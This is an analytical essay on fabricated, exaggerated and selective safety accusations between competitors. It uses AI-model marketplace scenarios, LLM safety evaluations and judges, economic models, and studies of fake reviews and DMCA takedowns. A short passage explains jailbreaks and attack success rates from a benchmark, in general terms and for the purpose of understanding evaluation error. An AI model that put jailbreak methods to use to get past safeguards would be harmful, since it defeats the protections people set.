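# False and Strategic Safety Accusations Between Competitors in AI

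## What a strategic false flag is and how it does harm

A strategic false flag is a fabricated, exaggerated or misleadingly selective report that a competitor's product is unsafe, insecure or unlawful, made to harm that competitor. A "flag" is any such report, true or false, to someone who can act on it. The term comes from social media, where Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, described flagging as a mechanism for reporting offensive content to a platform. A security researcher who reports a vulnerability in a program also raises a flag, as does a manufacturer who complains to a regulator about a rival's brakes. The accuser sends the flag, the accused is the party it names, and the recipient is the platform, regulator or public that acts on it.

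A penalty on one company can quickly send business to another. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the US Defense Department cut its use of them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The government made the accusation, and Axios does not suggest that OpenAI had any part in the label. Consumers, however, moved toward Anthropic, which rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

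An accusation can be true even if the competitor making it may gain from it. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that Elon Musk's company had launched its model Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing". He added that Google and OpenAI at least do something to assess safety before release and document what they find. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to suggest the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported. Both men's main claims could be true, since a company can run tests and publish nothing.

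The term also needs separating from the older and more familiar "false flag operation", in which someone acts under a borrowed identity so that the blame falls elsewhere, as ships once flew a neutral or enemy flag to get close to a target. A strategic false flag needs no disguise, and the accuser may sign it. The two can combine, though. In Google's *Complaint* (2023), the company alleged that a group led by two people had opened at least 65 accounts and sent thousands of fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, in order to push rival T-shirt sellers out of its search results. In one notice the senders claimed to represent Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023), so the identity was as false as the accusation. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* put the damage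 at over 100,000 businesses' websites removed and millions of dollars lost, which is the plaintiff's own figure. An injunction followed, as Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) reported. (The DMCA is the US copyright law behind such notices.)

### The five stages of a flag

Suppose that companies A and B both sell AI models through a cloud marketplace, where businesses rent software online. A reports to the marketplace that B's model gives dangerous advice about medicines. Like most flags between competitors, this one would pass through five stages.

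A strategic false flag starts with a claim, such as "B's model recommends dangerous doses of painkillers." How much A can say depends on the marketplace's reporting form. Among the social media forms that Crawford and Gillespie examined, the video service Vine let users submit a report with one click, but they couldn't give a reason or withdraw the report. YouTube asked for a category, the moment in the video and up to 500 characters of explanation. Reviewers looked at reports in some categories immediately and left others in the queue, so an accuser who knows this can choose the category that gets the quickest response.

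Then A attaches evidence, say forty transcripts of conversations with B's model and a test score. The marketplace does not see the conversations A left out, and it may not know which version of the model or which settings A used.

Next, the marketplace decides. On the platforms that Crawford and Gillespie described, a first reviewer settled many cases alone and passed only the unclear ones to a policy team. A reviewer at the marketplace might have an hour to decide, with no medical training and no access to B's records.

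The fourth step is the penalty, in which the marketplace hides B's listing for ten days while it investigates. A restriction that a recipient imposes before it has checked the flag is an interim penalty. When the recipient is the public, nobody imposes a formal restriction, but customers stop buying.

Last, B contests the flag. It reruns A's prompts, submits its own logs and asks the marketplace to restore its listing. This is hard to do well if the marketplace has not told B what the accusation was. Crawford and Gillespie found that YouTube gave no specific explanation when it removed a video.

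B may win on every point and still be harmed. A buyer who needed a model that week has signed with A and will not switch back just because B's listing is restored. B's engineers have spent ten days on transcripts. The marketplace's reviewers have spent time on the flag that they needed for a true report. If the flag was false, users have also gone without a product that was fit for use.

### Four kinds of flag, and the honest mistake

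Whether the flag was false depends on what A had in hand when it wrote to the marketplace.

A fabricated flag reports something that never happened. A either wrote the transcripts itself or took them from a different model and changed the name. B's logs should expose this, if the marketplace trusts them. Failing to reproduce the answers by rerunning the prompts is not proof of fabrication, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days.

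An exaggerated flag overstates a real incident. For example, B's model once named a dose slightly above the limit on the packet, and A reports that it "routinely gives lethal advice".

In a selective flag, every reported result is true, but the selection is misleading. For example, A might ask B's model 1,000 questions, get 996 sound answers and four bad ones, and submit the four without mentioning the other 996. Or A might turn off the safety filter that B supplies with the model without reporting it. The marketplace can authenticate every transcript and still misjudge the product.

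Lawyers made similar distinctions well before AI. WIPO's *Model Provisions on Protection Against Unfair Competition*, a non-binding template for national laws from the UN's intellectual property agency, cover any "false or unjustifiable allegation" that discredits another enterprise. One example of a false allegation is that a competitor's products are not "safe". A statement that is not strictly untrue can still count as unjustifiable if it is exaggerated or incomplete. The provisions require neither bad faith nor actual damage, so they cover more than strategic false flags, which involve intent to harm. A company that wrongly but sincerely called its rival's model dangerous could break a law based on this template without having made a strategic false flag.

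In a different version of this case, A discovers in March that B's model really does recommend dangerous doses. It keeps quiet until the morning in June when a hospital group is about to choose between the two companies, then sends the finding to the marketplace and a newspaper. A wanted to hurt B and succeeded, but the report is true, patients are at risk, and the marketplace ought to act on it. A true flag is therefore not a false flag, even when the accuser times or publicises it to do damage. The better complaint against A is that it let people go on getting bad advice for three months. Security researchers have a custom for such situations called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. A ignored this custom and may deserve criticism for that.

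Remedies for fabrication can easily suppress a report like this one. After receiving an invented flag, the marketplace might stop taking reports from competitors, discount anything that arrives just before a big sale, or demand a deposit that only a large company can afford. Each rule would deter some fabricators, but could also have kept the painkiller finding from reaching the marketplace. Competitors are often well placed to find such faults because they have the skills, the test equipment and a reason to look.

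The European Union (2019) set a different test in its directive on whistleblowers. People who report a breach keep their protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe at the time that the information was true. An honest mistake does not remove the protection, but knowingly reporting wrong or misleading information does, and the person's motives are irrelevant. The directive protects people who learn of breaches through their work, so a rival company could not rely on it. Still, the test suits the marketplace's problem fairly well. Whether to restrict B's model depends on whether the report is true, while A's knowledge and motives matter when the marketplace decides what to do about A.

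The remaining case is an honest mistake, in which A's engineers ran a test in good faith, misread the result and sent in a report that is wrong. To the marketplace, this looks just like a strategic false flag, because the claim, the kind of transcripts and the interested competitor are all the same. Crawford and Gillespie noted that people flag content as a prank, in a "skirmish between professional competitors", in revenge or to bully, and that it is often impossible to tell which. AI testing makes the problem worse, since a standard test can produce dozens of false accusations even when the engineer running it has no ill will.

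### How a test of an AI model goes wrong

Much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from safety evaluations, in which a tester sends the model a set of prompts and counts how often it gives a harmful or forbidden answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 plain prompts to eight models and then sent the same requests in jailbreak form. The measured share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The second figure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a prohibited response. A flag can mislead badly if the accuser doesn't specify which of the two rates it reports. "B's model gives dangerous advice" could refer to advice an ordinary patient would get or to advice A's engineers had to trick the model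 into giving.

Testers collect far more answers than people can read, so they give most of them to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is unsafe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) describe such judges as the main way to evaluate safety at scale. They tested 13 judges and found that the judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety departed from their built-in assumptions. If B sells its model to pharmacists, and the marketplace allows frank discussion of doses in that trade, such a judge might still mark the model's answers unsafe.

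A false positive is a safe answer that a judge marks unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe answer that it marks safe. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio, people reviewed 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found 314 of the answers safe, but the judge had marked 43 of those unsafe, a false-positive rate of about 14%. It had missed three of the 186 answers they found unsafe. In all 43 false positives, the model refused the request and then explained why it was dangerous, how to prevent the harm, or what to do instead, and the judge marked the answers unsafe because of their topic. An engineer at A who trusted that judge would sincerely but wrongly report 43 careful refusals as dangerous advice.

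False alarms far outnumber real ones when real danger is rare. Suppose B's model gives 1,000 answers and ten are dangerous. A judge with the error rates from SARSteer would catch nearly all ten, but it would also mark about 136 safe answers as unsafe, so roughly fourteen of every fifteen alarms would be false.

Repeated attempts add to this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that standard evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge marks any one of the model's answers as harmful. A tester who tries often enough will therefore probably get a false positive. The paper compared several judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that judge errors inflated the reported success of many attacks. Its sample was hard to judge because it contained only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful.

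Designers could make their judges less likely to flag answers, but then more dangerous answers would get through. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) illustrates this tradeoff with Qwen3Guard, a judge that can label an answer safe, unsafe or "disputed". Counting the disputed answers as unsafe raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 45.4% to 60.2%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 6.8% to 14.9%.

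Maple and colleagues say they tuned their judge to avoid misses, which they regard as the safety-critical error, accepting more false flags in return. Against human labels, it missed 16.4% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The 37.9% rate cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then have marked far more answers unsafe than it did, which was fewer than a fifth. So A cannot assume that a false-positive rate measured on one set of answers will hold in its own test of B.

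The marketplace faces the same tradeoff when A's report arrives. If it leaves the listing up and the report is true, someone may take a fatal dose, and the marketplace will have had a written warning. If it takes the listing down and the report is false, B loses ten days of sales and hardly anyone else notices. A recipient that considers the first error much worse than the second will act on weak evidence and accept many false alarms, which may well be the right policy when lives are at stake. But this policy also makes A's task easier if A is lying, because A only has to convince the recipient that B's model might be dangerous.

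## When a false accusation pays

Company A can estimate in advance whether lying about B's model would be worth the money. Let *G* be what A gains if the marketplace penalises B, and *s* the chance that it does. Let *c* be the cost of making the flag, *d* the chance that someone catches A in the lie, and *F* the fine A then pays. On average, a false flag pays if

*sG* > *c* + *dF*

Suppose B's suspension would bring A $10 million in new contracts, the marketplace suspends the accused after 30% of false flags, and preparing the report costs A $50,000. A false flag then has an expected gain of $3 million, or $2.95 million after the cost of the report. If the chance of detection is 5%, the fine has to reach about $59 million to cancel that gain. If the chance is 50%, a fine of $5.9 million is enough.

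Very large fines have two drawbacks. A start-up with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than $5 million, so a 5% chance of detection costs it at most $250,000 on average, however large the fine. Large fines also discourage honest reports. Suppose a doctor with nothing to sell finds a real fault in B's model, but sees a 1% risk that the marketplace will mistake the report for a lie. A $59 million fine gives that risk an expected cost of $590,000, and few doctors would send the report. At $5.9 million the expected cost is $59,000, which is still a lot to risk for a stranger's safety. Better detection allows smaller fines, but only if it comes from better investigation. If a marketplace catches more liars by convicting on thinner evidence, it also becomes more likely to fine the honest doctor.

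The marketplace can also lower *s* by checking flags before it acts. If it then suspended B on only 3% of false flags, A's expected gain would fall to $300,000, and a $5 million fine would deter A even with a 5% chance of detection. The drawback is that checking delays action on true flags.

Fines can lead dishonest accusers to select misleading evidence instead of fabricating it. Suppose the fine is $10 million. If A invents transcripts, it has a 30% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught, and loses about $2 million on average. If A instead submits four genuine bad answers and hides 996 good ones, its chance of success might be only 20%, but with a 2% chance of being caught, it gains $1.75 million on average.

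A's gain also depends on how many competitors share B's lost business. If five split it equally, each gets $2 million, but A alone bears the cost and the risk of a fine. A is most tempted to make a false accusation when A and B are the only serious candidates for a contract.

None of this shows that A lied, since a true report would bring A the same $10 million with far less risk of a fine.

### The recipient's choice

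The marketplace also has to estimate how likely a flag is to be true. Suppose that one product in ten has a dangerous flaw, that someone always flags a real flaw, and that a rival also flags half of the harmless products. Out of 100 products, the marketplace receives ten true flags and 45 false ones, so the chance that any given flag is true is 10 in 55, or about 18%.

Whether to suspend a product on an 18% chance that it is dangerous depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the marketplace considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a wrong suspension. If *p* is the chance that the flag is true, it should suspend when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 10%. So it suspends all 55 products. If a wrong suspension does one unit of harm, the 45 mistakes do 45 units, while ignoring every flag would have done 90. The marketplace's choice is sensible even though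 more than four-fifths of the products it suspends are harmless.

The accuser's identity matters because some accusers flag harmless products more often than others. If an independent tester wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless products, 69% of its flags would be correct. It is therefore reasonable to give less weight to a competitor's unsupported claim. But evidence can make the competitor's claim almost as reliable as the tester's unsupported one. Suppose the marketplace reruns A's prompts in a test that confirms nine in ten real flaws and wrongly confirms one in ten harmless products. A positive result would raise the chance that A's flag is true from 18% to 67%.

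A will also notice if every flag leads to a suspension. In that case *s* is 100% instead of 30%, and unless the fine is enormous, A has reason to flag all the harmless products instead of half. A flag then carries no information, so the chance that a flagged product has a flaw drops back to the original 10%. At exactly 10%, the marketplace is indifferent between suspending and waiting, because it weights a missed danger nine times as heavily as a needless suspension. A can therefore flag everything without ever giving the marketplace a clear reason to stop suspending the products it flags.

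A marketplace with a weighting of four to one would suspend a product only if the flag had at least a 20% chance of being true, so it would ignore flags that are true 18% of the time. But if it always ignored them, A would gain nothing by lying and would stop, and the remaining flags would be credible again. In theory, the two sides settle at a point where A flags about 44% of harmless products, which makes a flag true exactly 20% of the time. The marketplace then suspends just often enough for A to break even on a lie, which is 5.5% of the time with a $10 million fine and a 5% chance of detection.

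In this model, raising the fine to $100 million doesn't change how often A lies, but it lets the marketplace suspend on about half of all flags before lying becomes profitable. The larger fine therefore leads to more action on true reports and more wrong suspensions. Only a fine above $199 million stops the lying altogether, because A would then lose money even if suspension were certain. The earlier figure of $59 million was lower because it held *s* at 30% whatever A did. Real companies and marketplaces don't know these numbers and may never settle into such a balance, but a penalty for accusers clearly changes how recipients behave as well.

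### Raising rivals' costs and sabotaging contests

A can profit even if the marketplace eventually rejects its flag. Economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that cuts prices to drive out a competitor loses money immediately and gains only if the competitor leaves. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor must charge more or sell less straight away. The first firm can then raise its own price or take customers, even if the competitor stays in business. In their model, this tactic is profitable for a large firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

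Suppose A's flag leads the marketplace to require an outside medical audit of every new version of B's model. Even if B passes every audit, each one costs it money and delays a release by a month. A single legal bill would also hurt B, but it would help A less, because B would have no reason to charge more afterwards unless the bill left it too short of money to develop its next model. If the marketplace required audits from everyone, A would have to pay too, so it would benefit only if it could pass more cheaply than B, perhaps because it already employed doctors.

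These gains do not depend on *s*, so a false accusation can still benefit the accuser even if the marketplace never wrongly suspends anyone. A true flag also burdens B, but in that case patients may need the audits.

Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) deals with colleagues competing for a promotion. A worker can improve the odds by working harder or by hindering someone else. Both become more attractive as the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's grows, because a better chance of winning is then worth more. Lazear concluded that firms should pay workers more equally when those workers can sabotage one another.

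The same arithmetic applies to the hospital group choosing between A and B. If the contract is worth $10 million and the loser gets nothing, a false accusation that raises A's chance of winning from 40% to 60% is worth $2 million to A. Improving its model enough to raise its chances as much might cost A $3 million. If the hospital group instead gave $6 million of work to the winner and $4 million to the loser, the accusation would be worth only $400,000. Unfortunately, a model improvement that raised A's chances by the same amount would also be worth only $400,000.

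### When opposing parties bring out the truth

A's lie does little damage if B can correct it in time. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) studies when a decision-maker can rely on biased sources. In the paper's model, the sources can withhold facts but cannot fake them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present.

If only one party supplies information, the decision-maker has to be suspicious. For example, if a seller can prove how often its product fails, a wary buyer treats silence as a sign of the worst possible failure rate, so every seller with a better rate has reason to reveal it. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller wants and what facts it could have produced.

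When the parties have opposing interests, even a naive decision-maker can reach the right answer. If it is about to make a decision that the full facts would not support, a party that would do better under the right decision and can prove the missing facts will produce them. No wrong decision stands as long as there is always such a party. For example, if A submits four bad answers from a test, B submits the other 996, and the marketplace sees the whole test. Open argument between competitors should therefore work well against selective flags, whereas fines work badly because detection is so unlikely.

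Fabrication violates the model's central assumption. A can invent transcripts, B can alter its logs, and a reviewer may be unable to tell quickly which company faked its evidence. B may also lack the facts it needs, for instance if A keeps its prompts secret. Some facts are impossible to prove. No one can prove, for example, that no prompt will ever draw a dangerous answer from B's model.

The result also depends on the decision-maker waiting for both sides and understanding what they submit. An interim penalty takes effect before B replies, and a reviewer with an hour cannot read 1,000 medical conversations. Competitors' interests also sometimes align. If A's and B's models both recommend the same dangerous dose, neither company wants to raise it, and nobody speaks for the patients.

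### False criticism in hotel reviews

Researchers seldom observe fake criticism directly, because the companies that invent it try to hide their role. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) got round this in *Promotional Reviews* by comparing reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night through the site in the previous six months, so a hotelier would have had to buy a room to post a fake review of a neighbouring hotel there.

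In October 2011 the researchers collected ratings of 2,931 hotels in American cities ranked 25th to 75th by population. On average, 25% of a hotel's TripAdvisor reviews gave it one or two stars, compared with 15% of its Expedia reviews. The sites may have attracted different people, which could explain the difference, so the researchers tested whether it was larger for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre.

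The gap was 1.9 percentage points wider, and its size depended on the kind of neighbour. For a hotel near an independent hotel with a small owner, the gap was 4.7 points wider than for an isolated hotel, or about six extra bad reviews for a hotel with 120 reviews. The researchers attributed 1.7 of those points to the neighbour's independence, though the statistical evidence for that part is weaker. A neighbour whose owner had several hotels narrowed the gap by 2.5 points.

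Mayzlin and colleagues explain the difference by what each owner could lose. A fake review of a competitor helps one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel in the group. When an executive at Ireland's Clare Inn solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning badge on the hotel and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group. In the inequality, a bigger owner has a larger *F* for the same *G*. Owners who run their own hotels also keep the profits from a fake review, while an employee of a large group gains little.

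In their mathematical model, the effort a firm puts into faking criticism is *p*/(2*γt*), where *p* is the firm's price, *γ* is the damage it suffers if someone exposes the faking, and *t* is how strongly customers prefer one product over another for reasons other than quality. Doubling the damage halves the effort, while closer substitutes have a smaller *t* and so lead to more faking. Neighbouring hotels are close substitutes, but the researchers point out that two books on the same subject may help each other sell. An accusation against one AI model could likewise put a hospital off all of them, including A's.

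Customers in this model know how much faking to expect and subtract it, so nobody is fooled. The firms keep faking because customers would make the same deduction from a firm that stopped. If customers in a marketplace expected every competitor to exaggerate, they would underrate an honest report in the same way.

The users of the two sites may simply have different tastes, which is a serious worry for the study's findings about hotels praising themselves. The effects there shrank by about half when the researchers took account of the hotels' age, class, location and other features. The findings about neighbours held up much better. It is also hard to see why TripAdvisor users would especially dislike a hotel because a small owner runs the one next door. A comparison with Orbitz, another booking site, gave similar results, though some of the effects were smaller.

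Still, the researchers inferred the faking from these patterns without identifying a single fake review. They could estimate how the amount of fakery differed between kinds of hotel, but not the total, and they did not measure lost bookings. Expedia's rule also reduced the number of reviews, with the average hotel having 42 there against 120 on TripAdvisor. Requiring deposits on safety flags could similarly reduce the number of honest reports.

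### False criticism in peer review

In a laboratory, researchers can see who gave which score. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, had people draw pictures on a computer, submit them to exhibitions and review one another's work anonymously. The 144 participants each reviewed three pictures per round on a scale from 0 to 10, according to Balietti's account in The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. Every accepted picture earned a fixed sum in one version of the game, but in the competitive version the successful artists shared the reward, so keeping a competitor out left more for the others.

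Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but it also led some reviewers to mark down pictures that were competing with their own for the same exhibition. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. Because a low score from a competitor may be deserved, the researchers also collected 23,627 ratings from outsiders with no stake in the game. Reviewers rejected more pictures under competition, but the average quality of the accepted pictures did not improve because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones.

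*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) notes that a player interested only in winning this game did best by giving every competitor the lowest score. Most people seem to lie less than that. *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024) put 140 participants into groups of five and gave them three minutes to think of unusual uses for a piece of paper. Each player then scored all five answer sheets from 0 to 10, including their own. The player with the highest total won 500 Swedish kronor, about $50, and the others received 50 kronor.

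Only eight of the 140 players gave themselves 10 and everyone else 0. On average, players gave themselves 7.14 and their competitors 4.32. The gap reflects both false criticism and boasting, and some players may honestly have preferred their own ideas. The scores were still useful. The researchers ranked the answers separately by their number, variety and rarity, and found that the best player in a group won 38% of the time while the worst never won.

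Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that people hold back because they dislike others thinking they cheated. In their model, winning is worth 1 − *θc*, where 1 is the value of the prize, *c* is how much others believe the winner cheated (above, *c* was the cost of flagging), and *θ* is how much the winner minds. If A's managers feel the same way, they will make fewer false flags than the fines alone would suggest. Someone who hides behind dozens of accounts, as Google alleged in the T-shirt case, largely avoids this discomfort. It is also unclear whether people would show the same restraint over a $10 million contract as they did over $50.

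Careful manipulation is easy to miss. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that reviewers may lower some scores and raise others so that their overall pattern looks normal. Their test checks whether, across the whole group, reviewers' rankings of others help their own work more than chance would explain. A positive result indicates that some reviewers are manipulating their rankings, but doesn't identify which ones. Methods that stop reviewers from affecting their own rank remove the incentive to manipulate, but can make the final ranking less accurate when everyone is honest.

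Even small lies can change how people work. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm in which people stuffed and addressed envelopes and reported on their competitors' output. They often underreported it, though usually by a small amount. Workers expected this and so produced fewer envelopes.

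## Copyright notices and mass reports that take effect before anyone checks

Copyright notices are probably the best-documented flags that take effect before anyone checks them. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a website that stores its users' material does not have to pay for a user's copyright infringement if it removes the material quickly once the owner complains. A site that ignores a valid notice can lose that immunity, but it risks very little by removing an innocent item in good faith. The law therefore pushes every site to act like a marketplace that worries far more about missing a danger than about making a wrong suspension.

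### A takedown, step by step

Suppose two companies sell desk lamps on the same shopping site, and one sends the site a signed notice accusing the other of copying its product photographs. The notice identifies the photographs and the listing. Under section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the accuser must state that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised, and that the notice is accurate. It risks a perjury charge only if it falsely states that it has authority to act for the copyright owner. In *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that he knew of no such prosecution in the law's first 23 years.

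The site then removes the listing. Goldman (2026) points out in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that nobody has to compare the photographs first and that the accused gets no warning.

The accused can reply with a counter-notice, but the threat of perjury covers more there than in the original notice, because the accused must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must also give its name, address and telephone number and agree that a federal court may hear a case against it. The site sends a copy to the accuser. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the counter-notices it received about removals requested in the second half of 2023. It rejects a counter-notice that lacks a required detail or doesn't explain the uploader's right to the material, and "I gave credit to the copyright owner" is not enough of an explanation.

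To keep its protection against a claim by the accused, the site must restore the listing between 10 and 14 business days after the counter-notice arrives, unless the accuser goes to court first. A form that takes the accuser a few minutes to fill out therefore costs a lamp seller about two weeks of sales, even if the seller replies within the hour. At $500 a day, that is $7,000.

This timetable applies only to material that a site stores for its users, not to links in search results, so the T-shirt sellers in Google's lawsuit had no legal right to have their links restored within 14 business days.

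Some sellers lose much more than two weeks. Alper Automotive, which sold replacement stickers for car dashboards, had its listing off Amazon for 44 days in 2018, although it successfully contested every notice. Based on the daily sales and profit that a court later accepted, it lost about $3,100. The California Beach Company, which sold children's playpens, got up to 98% of its revenue through Facebook and Instagram. According to Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Leads to a Rare Damages Award*, someone named Du allegedly sent fake notices to both networks and to Amazon in the 2019 holiday season, and a court put the lost profits at $317,000. Goldman does not identify Du as a competitor, so the case shows how much well-timed notices can cost a seller, but not why Du sent them.

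### How many notices are false, and how many come from competitors

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter published the first large study of these notices in 2006. They examined 876 notices from 2002 to 2005 in Chilling Effects, a public archive that later became the Lumen database. Google had received 84% of them. Out-Law News' *Notice and takedown process is flawed, says analysis of Google notices* reported that competitors of the targeted sites sent 57% of the notices asking Google to remove links from its search results. The study's own summary, which sesomedia (2005) reproduced, uses the more cautious term "apparent competitors".

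The 57% is a share of senders and doesn't measure how many of them were lying. A competitor can have a valid complaint, for example when one lamp company copies another's photographs. Urban and Quilter separately found that 30% of all the notices raised an obvious question for a court, such as whether the law protected the material at all. Multiplying the two figures would not reliably give the rate of false notices from competitors, because competitors may have sent more or fewer doubtful notices than other senders.

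Critics objected to the sample before the full report came out. Scrivener's Error (2005), a legal blog, argued that only companies already sceptical of the law sent their notices to the archive. Goldman (2005), in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter*, also thought the data too skewed to support firm conclusions about policy. The objection applies less to the 57% figure than to the study's other results, because the archive held every notice that Google received in the period. But the figure describes one search engine twenty years ago, before automated notices overwhelmed the system.

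A decade later, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 100 million takedown requests made over six months, most of them to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. One notice on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a site that hosted "The Fall of the House of Usher", according to WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016). In all, 28.4% of the requests in the sample raised at least one question about their validity. This broad category includes requests that failed to identify the material properly and requests that targeted possibly lawful uses.

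The researchers also examined notices to Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the requests by hand. Of the requests they examined, 72% were questionable, but more than half of the sample came from one woman in Sweden. Without her requests, the share fell to 36.8%.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* pointed out that Google had helped pay for this work and that the researchers had read 1,826 web-search requests, not the 100 million that news reports implied. The sample was large enough, because chance would typically move the 4.2% by less than one percentage point and the 28.4% by about two. The researchers were also right to keep their original sample of image notices, despite the critique's suggestion to draw a new one, because the woman in Sweden really did send all those notices. The critique's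 stronger objection was that the study counted clerical errors together with abuse. A sender who leaves out a web address has not made a false accusation, so the 28.4% is much too high as an estimate of lies.

The statistics in the 2016 study are also weak evidence about competitors. Software produced most of the web-search requests, and an error such as confusing a singer with a short story is not a deliberate attack. The evidence about competition comes from interviews with 29 online services. Many of the smaller services, and most of the others, described people who deliberately misused notices "to harass competitors", settle personal disputes or silence critics. Most of the smaller services also said they removed material even when they doubted the claim. These accounts confirm the tactic exists, but the researchers could not count how often competitors used it.

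False copyright claims can succeed on a large scale. In *Copyrighting copywrongs*, Seng (2021) analysed three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. A former Microsoft employee had wrongly claimed to own 259,731 pieces of online content, and recipients rejected only 2,950 of those claims (1.14%). Seng does not say that the man was competing with anyone, so the case is evidence about how recipients handle false claims rather than about how competitors behave.

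YouTube publishes the most useful recent figures because its staff try to separate deliberate abuse from mistakes. Anyone can ask it to remove a video through a public web form. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* reported that YouTube classed 8.6% of those requests as abusive in the first half of 2021. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* put the share at 6.17% in the second half of 2023 and still above 6% in 2025. Uploaders filed about 267,000 counter-notices in 2025, contesting 9.9% of removals, which implies about 2.7 million removals. If so, YouTube's reviewers caught at least 160,000 probable false claims of ownership that year.

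The 6% includes only requests that YouTube's reviewers rejected as likely lies. If a false request fooled them, YouTube counted it as a successful removal. Successful removals made up 86.3% of web-form requests in late 2023, and no one knows how many of them were based on false claims. YouTube lists "Competitor" as one of four common types of abuser, alongside people who impersonate someone else, suppress criticism or pretend to have made a video first. Its examples include creators who try to remove a video that competes for the same audience. YouTube doesn't publish a count for each type, so the 6% is not a rate of sabotage by competitors.

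Abuse is much rarer in tools that only some people may use. In late 2023, YouTube found no abuse in the form it reserves for large rights holders, and a rate below 1% in a matching tool with limited access. The restrictions probably keep out some abusers, and established companies, like the hotel owners with several properties, also have more to lose if they are caught. Companies with access can still make honest mistakes. A news channel once uploaded NASA's public footage of a Mars rover to YouTube's automatic matching system, which then made claims against other channels that had used the same footage, including NASA's own.

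Google's search engine handles far more takedown requests and checks them less closely. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, it received over five billion in 2025, or nearly 10,000 a minute. It removed about 54% of the links and took no action on about 3%. Most of the remaining links were not in its index or were duplicates. TorrentFreak notes that Google is good at spotting mistaken requests against sites with a large audience and an established reputation, such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. A small shop's website has neither, and small shops are the most likely to have a rival who would file a false request.

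### Notices from impostors

An accuser that owns no copyright can send notices by impersonating a company that does. TorrentFreak's *‘Impostors’ Manipulate Google With Fake Takedown Request* reported that in 2018 people posing as Netflix, Disney and other rights holders sent Google thousands of notices, apparently to push competing sites down in its search results. Some of the names were slightly wrong, such as "Walt Disney LTD". Two companies that send notices for film studios, MUSO and Blue Efficience, confirmed that impostors were using their names.

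Many of the targets were pirate sites, and many of the links did lead to pirated films, so those notices reported real infringement under a false name. A real studio could rightfully have sent them, and the public lost nothing it was entitled to see, but a pirate gained an advantage over other pirates. The owner of a furniture store also complained that a competitor had used the method to take down the store's links. If he was right about who did it, that was a strategic false flag in the full sense. TorrentFreak inferred the senders' purpose from the pattern of notices and the site owners' complaints, and nobody proved who the senders were. Google recognised some of the fakes and left the links alone, but missed others.

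In the T-shirt case, Google went further and sued two named defendants. On 27 September 2024, Judge Edward Davila granted Google a default judgment because the defendants never responded. He permanently banned the two men from sending Google false copyright claims, opening Google accounts or using Google's services to promote their products (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Google had sought damages as well as a ban in its complaint (Google, 2023), but it asked for no money when it requested the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

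Google's lawsuit is the clearest allegation of mass false notices between competitors, but it ended in a default judgment, so no one challenged Google's evidence. The ban may also be hard to enforce against two people in Vietnam who allegedly used dozens of accounts. The T-shirt sellers they targeted received nothing from the judgment.

### Why the penalty for lying rarely deters

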